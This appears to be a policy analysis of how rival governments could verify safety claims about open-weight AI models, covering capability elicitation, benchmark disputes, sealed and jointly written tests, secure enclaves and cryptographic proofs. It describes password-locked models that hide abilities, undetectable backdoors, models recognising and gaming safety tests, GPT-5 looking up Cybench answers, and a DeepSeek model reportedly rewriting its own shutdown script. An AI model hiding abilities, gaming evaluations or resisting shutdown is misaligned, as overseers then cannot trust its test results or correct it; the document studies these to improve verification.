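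OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. It compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training had no such reduction, and found that gpt-oss was no weaker in biology than its general scores would predict. Halving the data is a much milder measure than removing it, but a developer that says it "filtered" its data may mean either, so a verifier should measure the model's ability directly.

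Wallace and colleagues also list ways they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try to restore the biology documents OpenAI had removed. A rival government could try to address all three limitations using the published weights. It could not fully repeat the comparison with o3, because the team used a version of o3 without refusals for biology, which OpenAI has never offered to the public.

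Testing 20 models a year at $1 million each would cost $20 million, which would not be a serious obstacle. A harder problem is that the tester has to create the dangerous model to measure it, and then keep it from being stolen. The developer's government could also find a rival's worst-case biology test hard to distinguish from weapons research.

Testers have few established methods to follow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools for open models as limited. Some later government testers have also done less than OpenAI did to draw out models' full ability. AISI says its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models probably understates the open models' abilities slightly because its staff made no special effort to draw them out.

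### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds to what people could already do with existing models. A tester can approximate it as

marginal capability = worst-case score of the new model − worst-case score of the best available model

A released model and the models it is compared with must be treated the same way before they are scored. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. That was a cautious choice for a company judging its own model, but a hostile government could use the same method to make a rival's release look more dangerous than it was.

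The result also depends on which existing model the tester chooses for comparison. An open model that trails the best closed models may still add a lot of risk, because the companies behind the closed models can monitor for misuse and ban the people responsible. Comparing it with the best existing open model better shows what the release changes for someone who wants to avoid monitoring. DeepSeek's tiers use both comparisons.

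Marginal risk can stay small while the total danger becomes large. If each release may exceed the best open model by 5 points on some test, ten successive releases can raise the score by 50 points without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Developers also have a reason to wait under this rule, because once one company has published a dangerous model, every other company can publish an equally dangerous one and truthfully report that it adds no risk.

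### Kimi K3 as a worked case

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is an example of a marginal comparison. The two institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

In one test, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI report that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

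The models ranked in the same order on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, Kimi K3 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

Kimi K3 was six steps and about 8 percentage points ahead of the best open model of the time, but 11.5 steps and 44 points behind the leading closed models. These results would probably place it in L2, DeepSeek's middle tier, for cyberattacks. Under a rule that compared it only with the closed models, it would have counted as adding no risk.

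Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a result that averages don't show and that may matter most to a defender. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access. Ten attempts are too few to establish how often this would happen, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.3 to 45 percent. The two most capable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

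An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 65 percent of the time. AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so ten would cost about $460. Real networks are harder to attack, however. The simulated one has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker can fail repeatedly without being stopped.

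These scores do not measure Kimi K3's worst case. The institutes could not fine-tune the model before Moonshot published the weights, and the way it was hosted limited them to a few tests. Removing refusals might have changed little, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But training it on attacks or giving it better software might have raised its scores.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. The assessment shows that governments can measure marginal risk before a release becomes permanent, but only if they can use the model beforehand. A fuller test requires the weights, which governments can't get until release unless the developer shares them early.

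A Chinese institute could have checked only part of the comparison. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their server-side safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't do. The institute could repeat the tests on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but it would have to take the figure of 28.5 steps on trust.

### Abilities that tests may not reveal

All of these tests measure what the testers managed to get a model to do, so *Deep Ignorance* describes its attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst case. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers used poor prompts, weak software or too little training. AISI could not tell from its network tests whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

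A developer could also hide an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password. Sometimes it also brought back abilities that the examples did not cover.

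In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used a method based on circuit breaking to make a model's hidden abilities harder to recover. Clever prompts still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but on code-writing tasks only fine-tuning did. This makes open models easier to test, because a verifier with the weights can fine-tune them as much as it likes, but would need the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed model.

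Fine-tuning is less reliable when testers cannot supply good demonstrations. If a model could do something in biology that no human expert can, nobody could write them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often works without demonstrations, but testers still need a way to recognise a good answer, which in biology might require dangerous experiments.

Cryptography sets a harder limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it, a secret trigger that changes its behavior. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are strings of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds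 one.

Testers without the secret key could not detect the backdoor by sending any practical number of harmful requests, because they would have to forge a signature to trigger it. If that meant guessing 128 binary digits, a tester who sent a billion guesses every second for a million years would have less than one chance in a thousand trillion of succeeding.

Someone who examined the weights might still notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers some simple types of network, not the large language models governments want to test, but it does rule out a general method that finds every backdoor in every model.

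A criminal who downloads the model can't use an ability locked this way, because he doesn't have the key either. But the developer or its government could use the ability, and could publish the key after the model had passed its tests. Every existing copy would then become more dangerous at once, without any change to its weights or hash.

A verifier can therefore report how much work it took to draw out a given level of ability, and another government can repeat that work. To conclude that the model lacks an ability, a verifier would also need to know how the developer trained it.

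## Making the results believable to the other government

A government can test a rival's model carefully, reach the right answer and still convince nobody. The rival may suspect the testers of choosing questions its model would fail. Third countries deciding whose models to use may believe neither government, because both have companies to promote.

### Public tests and secret tests

Anyone can repeat a public test, including the government that dislikes the result. But developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident when copies get into the training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Secret questions avoid this problem, but outsiders have to trust that the tester used fair questions and a correct answer key, and treated every model the same way.

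The kind of test affects how far behind open models appear to be. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

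Training on public questions could explain this difference, but there are other possibilities. Outside testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through a hosting company that promises not to keep data, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones, in which case they would do worse on unfamiliar questions even if nobody had trained them on the familiar ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open models.

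Test questions are also easier to keep private when the model is open, because a tester can run it on its own machines and the developer never sees them. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to servers outside the tester's control, and CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. *How far behind are open models* notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and that the ARC-AGI reasoning tests have been partly exposed by being sent to outside servers. Such exposure could raise the scores of closed models and make open ones look further behind than they are.

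### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

These problems came up in the argument over CAISI's May 2026 finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months. CAISI combined the results of nine tests in five fields into a single rating, using a method called item response theory. Psychologists developed it for exams, to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

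*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points means tenfold odds of success. For two models with ratings R_A and R_B attempting the same task,

odds for A / odds for B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

V4 Pro was rated 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These ratings imply that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 percent. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

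DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, a difference of about 200 points from CAISI's rating. The 95 percent confidence interval for V4 Pro is only 28 points either way, so luck in the answers can't explain the disagreement. The choice of tests might, because V4 Pro did much worse on three of them than on the rest:

| Test | Questions | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly secret | 63% | 46% |
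| PortBench (software) | Secret | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| Average of three mathematics tests | Public | 94% | 96% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object to CAISI's results on three benchmarks. CAISI gave V4 Pro only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest of its score. PortBench is CAISI's own private test. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

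The three contested tests would make up half of the rating if it were based only on the nine tests that V4 Pro took. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and each test equal weight within its field, so ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only tests in their fields, would count for 20 percent each and PortBench for 10 percent. The actual shares may differ somewhat because the calculation also used older tests that other models had taken.

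CAISI has a good argument for relying on difficult tests. In item response theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model solves it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.04 for one it solves 96 percent of the time, so the harder task is more than six times as informative. The mathematics tests barely separate the leading models, so V4 Pro's small advantage on them doesn't show that it is as capable overall.

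A single rating still poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, because the rating depends on how much weight the tester gives each skill. For a pledge about cyberattacks, a government would do better to report the cyber result separately, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 in July.

The criticism of the ARC-AGI-2 scoring is weaker. According to a comment under *How far behind are open models*, the official scores were about 69 percent for Opus 4.6 and 85 percent for GPT-5.5, while CAISI gave them 63 and 79 percent. CAISI's method therefore lowered the American scores too, but without an official score for V4 Pro, nobody can tell whether it lowered all three equally. V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secret benchmarks don't explain the whole gap.

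The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's claim that the gap was widening. It notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". But Epoch AI, which is not a government body, also found a slight increase. Its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag at four months, compared with an average of three in October 2025.

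CAISI does not appear to have answered its critics publicly. In May it promised a fuller account of its method and a detailed description of PortBench. Its July report adds some detail about the method but describes PortBench in only two sentences. CAISI also left ARC-AGI-2 out of the July ratings without explanation. The six-month lag it found for GLM-5.2 is therefore not directly comparable with the eight-month lag it found for V4 Pro.

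### How the set-up changes a score

CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the public test of exploit development. The assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published six days later gives the same model 24 percent on the same test and does not explain the difference.

The first score has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the second is equally precise, two runs with the same set-up should agree to within about 2.5 points 95 percent of the time. The two scores differ by about 2.6 points, so chance could explain the gap, but a change in the set-up is at least as plausible. For the first result, CAISI used its own version of ExploitBench and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint assessment does not list its settings.

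A difference of 2.6 points hardly affects the comparison with the leading American models. But if a treaty set a limit of 23 percent, GLM-5.2 would comply with it according to one report and violate it according to the other.

The American side of the comparison is harder to check. The joint assessment gives an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models but, as Shen reports, does not name them. The highest score in CAISI's report six days earlier was 57.2 percent, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Newer models could easily account for the increase, but a Chinese institute trying to check the average wouldn't know which models to test.

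Even a well-documented set-up involves a choice about what is fair. CAISI gives all models the same simple agent software and a fixed token budget. Brand and Lambert would prefer to test each model using prompts written for it and the software that suits it best, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Equal conditions make a comparison easier to repeat, but testing each model under its best conditions shows more about what a capable attacker could do. Each government could therefore choose the method that suits its own interests and defend that choice honestly.

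Small changes to the questions also affect scores. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure* (2025) finds that models' sensitivity to such changes systematically biases measured performance, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1. It proposes clustered bootstrapping, which recalculates the score many times from random selections of the results while keeping related results together. If testers reported the resulting range, critics would find it harder to present ordinary variation as evidence of manipulation.

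A tester can also increase confidence in a score by publishing transcripts of what the models did. On Cybench, a public set of 40 cyber tasks, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 did so in one. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. Someone who saw only the scores would have credited the American models with solving those tasks. CAISI now recommends that testers review transcripts, close such loopholes and standardise what an agent may use during a test.

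Recent models also often recognise tests. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the Chinese models that do this. If one government's test looks more artificial than the other's, the same model may behave differently in each.

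### What each side suspects

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that Beijing cannot separate tests built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make those models. In Dong's account, Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider has checked, however sincere, and each government's position hardens the other's.

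Beijing has some grounds for its suspicion. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on advanced chips. Dong complains that access to the strongest American models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic first shared Mythos through a programme that included no Chinese institutions, and that its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese testers therefore cannot independently check some of the scores that make Chinese models look weak.

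Americans also have reason to be suspicious. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, but a foreign government can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

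The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is technically possible, but it means a good test result would not necessarily reassure the committee. The committee's report has a classified annex, and any evidence in it cannot help persuade Beijing or a third country.

A tester gains some credibility by publishing results that its own side would rather not see. CAISI reported GPT-5's shortcuts on Cybench and found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Publishing these findings doesn't prove that CAISI's other results are fair, but an agency that cared only about promoting American companies would be unlikely to publish them.

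Dong argues that the two countries should develop tests that third parties can repeat, so that cooperation depends less on goodwill, and rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Dong accepts that they will still disagree about where to put the red lines and where the test data comes from. Several methods could narrow these disagreements, but none would remove them.

### Sealing a test in advance

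A tester can prove that it did not write or change a secret test after seeing the results:

1. Before the model's release, the tester puts the questions, answer key, grading rules and software settings into one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash.
2. The developer publishes the weights.
3. The tester runs the test and publishes the score, along with the hashes of the weights.
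4. The tester publishes the test file. Anyone can confirm that it matches the original hash and repeat the test on the same weights.

The random number stops an outsider from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash. The questions remain secret until the weights are public, so the developer cannot train on them.

The tester could still cheat by sealing many tests and opening only one. Suppose it seals 20 equally difficult tests, each with a standard error of 3 points, and opens the one on which the rival's model scores lowest. On average, that score will be 5.6 points below the model's true level. A public register of every sealed test could prevent this if the tester had to open them all by a fixed date.

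A hash also can't show that the questions were fair, or that the tester kept them from its own country's companies. An American agency could fill a test with tasks that Chinese models are known to do poorly on, seal it properly and publish it on time. Critics could at least read the published questions and explain in detail why the test was unfair.

Once a test's questions are revealed, the next developer can train on them, so a government would need a new test for each round. The new questions might be harder or easier than the old ones. The tester could correct for this by running each new test on older open models, whose weights stay the same, and using item response theory to put all the results on one scale.

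If a test is too dangerous to publish, the tester might show the rival a random sample of the questions and keep the rest secret. If 30 of 300 questions were unfair, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time, though the rival would still see 30 dangerous questions. To choose the sample, each government could pick a secret number and publish its hash. Both would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the questions. Neither could steer the selection, because each would have committed to its number before learning the other's.

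### Tests written by both sides

If both governments help write a test, neither can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. But both also know the questions and could give them to their own developers. Everyone's models might then pass, and the public would learn very little from the test.

To reduce this risk, each government could write half the test, seal it, and reveal it only after the developers on both sides had finalized their models' weights. The results might also expose a home advantage. Suppose an American model scores 80 percent on the American half and 72 percent on the Chinese half, while a Chinese model scores 68 and 74 percent. The American model leads by 12 points on the American questions and trails by 2 on the Chinese ones. Its overall lead of 5 points depends on counting the halves equally, so the governments should publish the results for each half.

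A home advantage can arise without cheating. Chinese models may have learned more from Chinese text, and each country's experts may worry about different kinds of misuse. The governments would still have to decide which questions to include in the test.

Both governments would also have to send technical experts, because diplomats can agree that a test should cover cyberattacks but can't judge whether a particular exploit is a fair test question. When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the American team consisted mainly of technical experts and the Chinese team mainly of political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

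### Parallel runs

The two governments could also run an agreed test separately on the same weights. Each would seal its results before seeing the other's, so that neither could adjust its score in response. A government that reported a false score for a public test would run a considerable risk of being caught, because a university in a third country could repeat the test.

GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores show that tests conducted honestly may produce different results, even when the same agency takes part in both. The governments should therefore agree beforehand on the test set-up and how far their results may differ, and exchange transcripts if the difference is larger. This would work much better for open models than for closed ones, because outsiders can't switch off a closed model's server-side filters.

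MacCarthy and Schonander favour a looser arrangement of "parallel" discussions, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side shares its testing methods without demanding a concession in return. Sheehan suggested in October that technical exchanges could cover models that behave differently once they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges would not settle whether a particular model had broken a pledge, but they might give both sides' engineers the same way of running a test, so that later disagreements would be about the model rather than the testing software.

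### Testers from other countries

A neutral tester could hold secret questions from both governments and report only the scores. It would need enough computing power to run the largest models, staff who could fine-tune them, and the security to protect dangerous material. It would also have to be independent of the two countries that supply most of the world's leading AI. Few countries could meet all these conditions.

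Most joint testing so far has been among governments that already cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024 and since renamed, ran a pilot test using software from two members, Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Project Moonshot). The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. UK AISI reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice for evaluations.

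These exercises have mainly helped allies work together in practice. Institutes in different countries can now use the same software, and the British and American testers published joint results for Kimi K3 within a week of its launch. But China does not belong to the network, so the exercises do not show that rivals will accept the results. Beijing might well doubt that a British or Japanese confirmation of an American finding is independent, since both countries are American allies.

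Singapore is a more promising host. Its testing software has already been used in a multinational exercise, and it has working relationships with both powers. Chinese organisations could also help, because Beijing would find it harder to blame American commercial interests for their findings. For example, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. Washington might question how freely such an organisation could publish a result that embarrassed its government, so it would probably want a foreign partner to repeat the test.

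Companies and non-profits are not necessarily neutral. Critics had reason to question FrontierMath, a benchmark run by an independent research group, because OpenAI had access to it. A neutral tester should therefore disclose who pays it, who has seen its questions and which developers gave it special access.

### What a shared test can teach a rival

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on research on verification methods or shared safety procedures. This is partly because testers have to draw out a model's full ability, and the techniques they use can make it more capable. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A government that shared a better technique for cyber tests might improve its rival's cyberattacks.

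The test can also help someone build a dangerous model. Automatic grading gives each attempt a score, which reinforcement learning requires, so a developer could train a model on the shared tasks until it became good at them. Even without training on the tasks, the developer could use the scores to identify the most dangerous version of its model.

Sharing cyber and biology tests carries somewhat different risks. A realistic cyber test may reveal which systems a government considers vulnerable, or include a flaw that defenders haven't yet fixed. ExploitBench is suitable for a public test because it uses old, patched flaws, which are safer to share, though models may have seen published accounts of them. A biology test may reveal which steps in making a weapon experts consider most difficult. Its answer key may also explain how to overcome them, and no patch can make that knowledge safe to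 share.

Governments can share some parts of a test more safely than others. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing general software for running evaluations, such as Inspect and Project Moonshot. Rivals could also use harmless subjects to check that their methods agree, then each apply the same method privately to dangerous ones. This would show that both could run a test properly, but neither could confirm the other's results on the dangerous subjects.

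Evaluators can also test a model without revealing the questions, and secure hardware might prove that the test ran as described. The proof would not show that the questions were good, so an expert whom both governments trusted would have to read them.

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are easier to share than tests of its abilities because they don't need the correct answers. A list of harmful requests reveals little about how to carry them out if it leaves out technical detail. The two governments could publish such a list after each round and let anyone repeat the test on open models. To test worst-case ability in biology, a verifier would have to withhold the questions, the answers and probably its training methods. The rival would therefore have much less reason to believe the biology result, even if the same careful team ran both tests.

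## Checking what happened before release and on the developer's servers

A rival government can learn a great deal from a model's published weights, but not enough to settle four claims a developer might make: that it tested the model before release and got the results it reported, that it removed dangerous material from the training data, that filters protect its hosted service, and that it is withholding stronger models and keeping them secure. Checking any of these requires evidence from inside the company, and the inspected state has to decide how much access to allow.

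### Whether the tests took place

A verifier could start with the developer's own records, such as test plans, transcripts, computing bills and the minutes of the body that approved the release (at DeepSeek, the ethics committee). A company could write all of these after the release. To show that it didn't, it could put a hash of the records in a public log on the day testing ended. The log would prove that the records existed before the release, but not that they were true.

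Open weights make the records easier to check. Once the model is public, the verifier can pick transcripts at random and rerun their prompts on the same weights. If the developer had made up 10 percent of the transcripts, a random sample of 50 would include at least one fake 99.5 percent of the time. Recognising a fake is harder, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that even the software and the way the hardware groups requests can change the results. The verifier would therefore have to calculate how likely the model was to give the recorded answer, rather than look for an exact match.

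Developers can also choose what to leave out of their records. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. A company could do the same with a safety test, but some of its staff would know about the unpublished results.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden test result has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64 percent if 20 people know but only 14 percent if three do, and three people may be enough to hide one bad result.

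Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies, although a small group can rehearse its story. Both methods require the state to let employees talk in confidence to people who work for a rival government, and not to punish them for it, which is a lot to ask.

A company worried about its trade secrets might prefer the method in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), in which an AI auditor runs inside secure hardware, reads confidential project files and answers questions about them. The inspectors never see the files. But the auditor sees only the files the company supplies, so it can't find a test the company left out.

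Supervised access would produce new evidence by letting foreign testers run their own tests before release, on the developer's premises or in a third country, with its staff watching. The developer of an open model has much less to lose from theft than the developer of a closed one, because it plans to publish the weights anyway. Theft would matter more if the test results led it to cancel the release. The testers take the greater risk, because the developer could record their questions.

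The developer could also cheat by giving testers a safer model than the one it plans to publish. Testers can guard against this by recording the hashes of the files they test. If the published files have different hashes, the test result doesn't cover them.

### An attested test, step by step

Secure hardware can hide the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the testers. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key.

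Trask and colleagues, a team from Google and several outside organisations, used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and covered weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. No model had ever processed them. The outside evaluator was AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. The general procedure goes like this:

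1. **Starting the enclave.** One party rents the hardware and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but can't look inside.
2. **Checking the software.** Each party asks the chip for an attestation, which contains hashes of the software in the enclave, and compares them with the hashes it expects. It includes a new random number in its request, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation.
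3. **Sealing the secrets.** The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. **Approving the code.** Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, but those parts can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. **Running the test.** Once both have approved, the enclave puts the questions to the model.
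6. **Releasing the result.** The enclave sends the result to whichever parties agreed to receive it, and then shuts down.

In the pilot, AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers without seeing the weights, and the set-up was meant to hide the questions from Google. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test of the same model using its own secret prompts.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that would be especially useful for open models. Its enclave signs a statement that links the final score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. When the developer later releases the weights, anyone can compare their hash with the logged one. A match would show that this exact model got this score before release, even if the questions stay secret. The evaluator supplies the questions, so it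 also knows how many versions the developer tried.

The Google pilot fell short of the full procedure. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, but it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and confirm that they get the same hash. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation through its own service. A friendly auditor may accept that, but a rival government has little reason to.

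Even without these gaps, a verifier has to trust whoever made the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. This reassures most businesses, but the chips and cloud services in these prototypes come from American companies, and Beijing could suspect Washington of ordering them to collude. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several kinds of hardware so that each side can choose which attestation to believe. The two governments could include a Chinese chip. However, breaking any one of the enclaves would be enough to leak the questions and the weights.

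The inspected state may also own the building where the hardware sits. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, enclaves have become cheap to run partly because their makers gave up some resistance to physical attacks. A government would expect a rival to have a laboratory and plenty of time for such an attack. The two governments could put the machine in a room that both guard, but this would bring back much of the inconvenience that remote attestation is supposed to avoid.

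Cost is no longer a serious objection. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Trask and colleagues used a graphics processor that supports enclaves and reported less than 5 percent extra computation. But their pilot used a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors working together, and they have not yet tried this with a group of machines.

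### Proving a score with mathematics

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a test score from such proofs. The developer publishes a hash of its secret weights, then proves for each test question that a model with that hash produced the answer. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they show this without revealing the weights.

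A much simpler check shows why this can work. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that matrices A and B multiply to give C. The verifier chooses a random column of numbers, *r*, and checks whether

A(B*r*) = C*r*

For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If both sides calculate with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, the probability that a wrong C passes is at most 1/*p*, which is less than one in two billion for the prime that Solberg uses. Real proof systems use related but more complex checks, which also cover the rest of the model and don't require the verifier to have the matrices.

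These systems can now handle much larger models in much less time. South and colleagues used a language model with 250,000 parameters, and one proof took 46 minutes. In November 2026, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model about 130,000 times larger, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That proof costs 6.4 cents, so proving a safeguard test with 300 requests of this length would cost about $19.

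Long tasks are still expensive to prove. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack in which a model can process up to 100 million tokens. At Solberg's rate, proving an attempt of that length would cost at least $1,560 and take one processor 26 days. The developer would also have to prove what happened on the simulated network.

Each of Solberg's proofs leaks a little information about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs leak enough to reveal them, so the proofs are meant for open models. But a verifier that has the weights can run the test itself with about a fortieth of the computation or less, so the proofs would mainly help people without the hardware to run the model.

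The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret and works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model alone. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and even the option that covers a whole reply will accept a reply that someone has cut short. In a safeguard test, a developer could use this to cut off an answer just before it became harmful.

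Ordinary AI hardware rounds numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so these systems prove the output of a slightly different model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. The two versions could refuse different requests, so a pledge would have to specify which one it covers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a developer trains its model on the test questions. The developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot adapt the model to them. It still sees the questions, though, because it has to run them to produce the proof. A government could use this method for harmful requests that it plans to publish anyway, but would need an enclave for secret questions about biological weapons.

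| Prototype | Largest language model | Running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (proof) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per proof and a 219-gigabyte key | Far too slow for large models |
| Schnabl and colleagues (enclave) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the cost of a graphics processor | Relies on the hardware vendor |
| Liang and colleagues (proof) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Times cover only the main operations |
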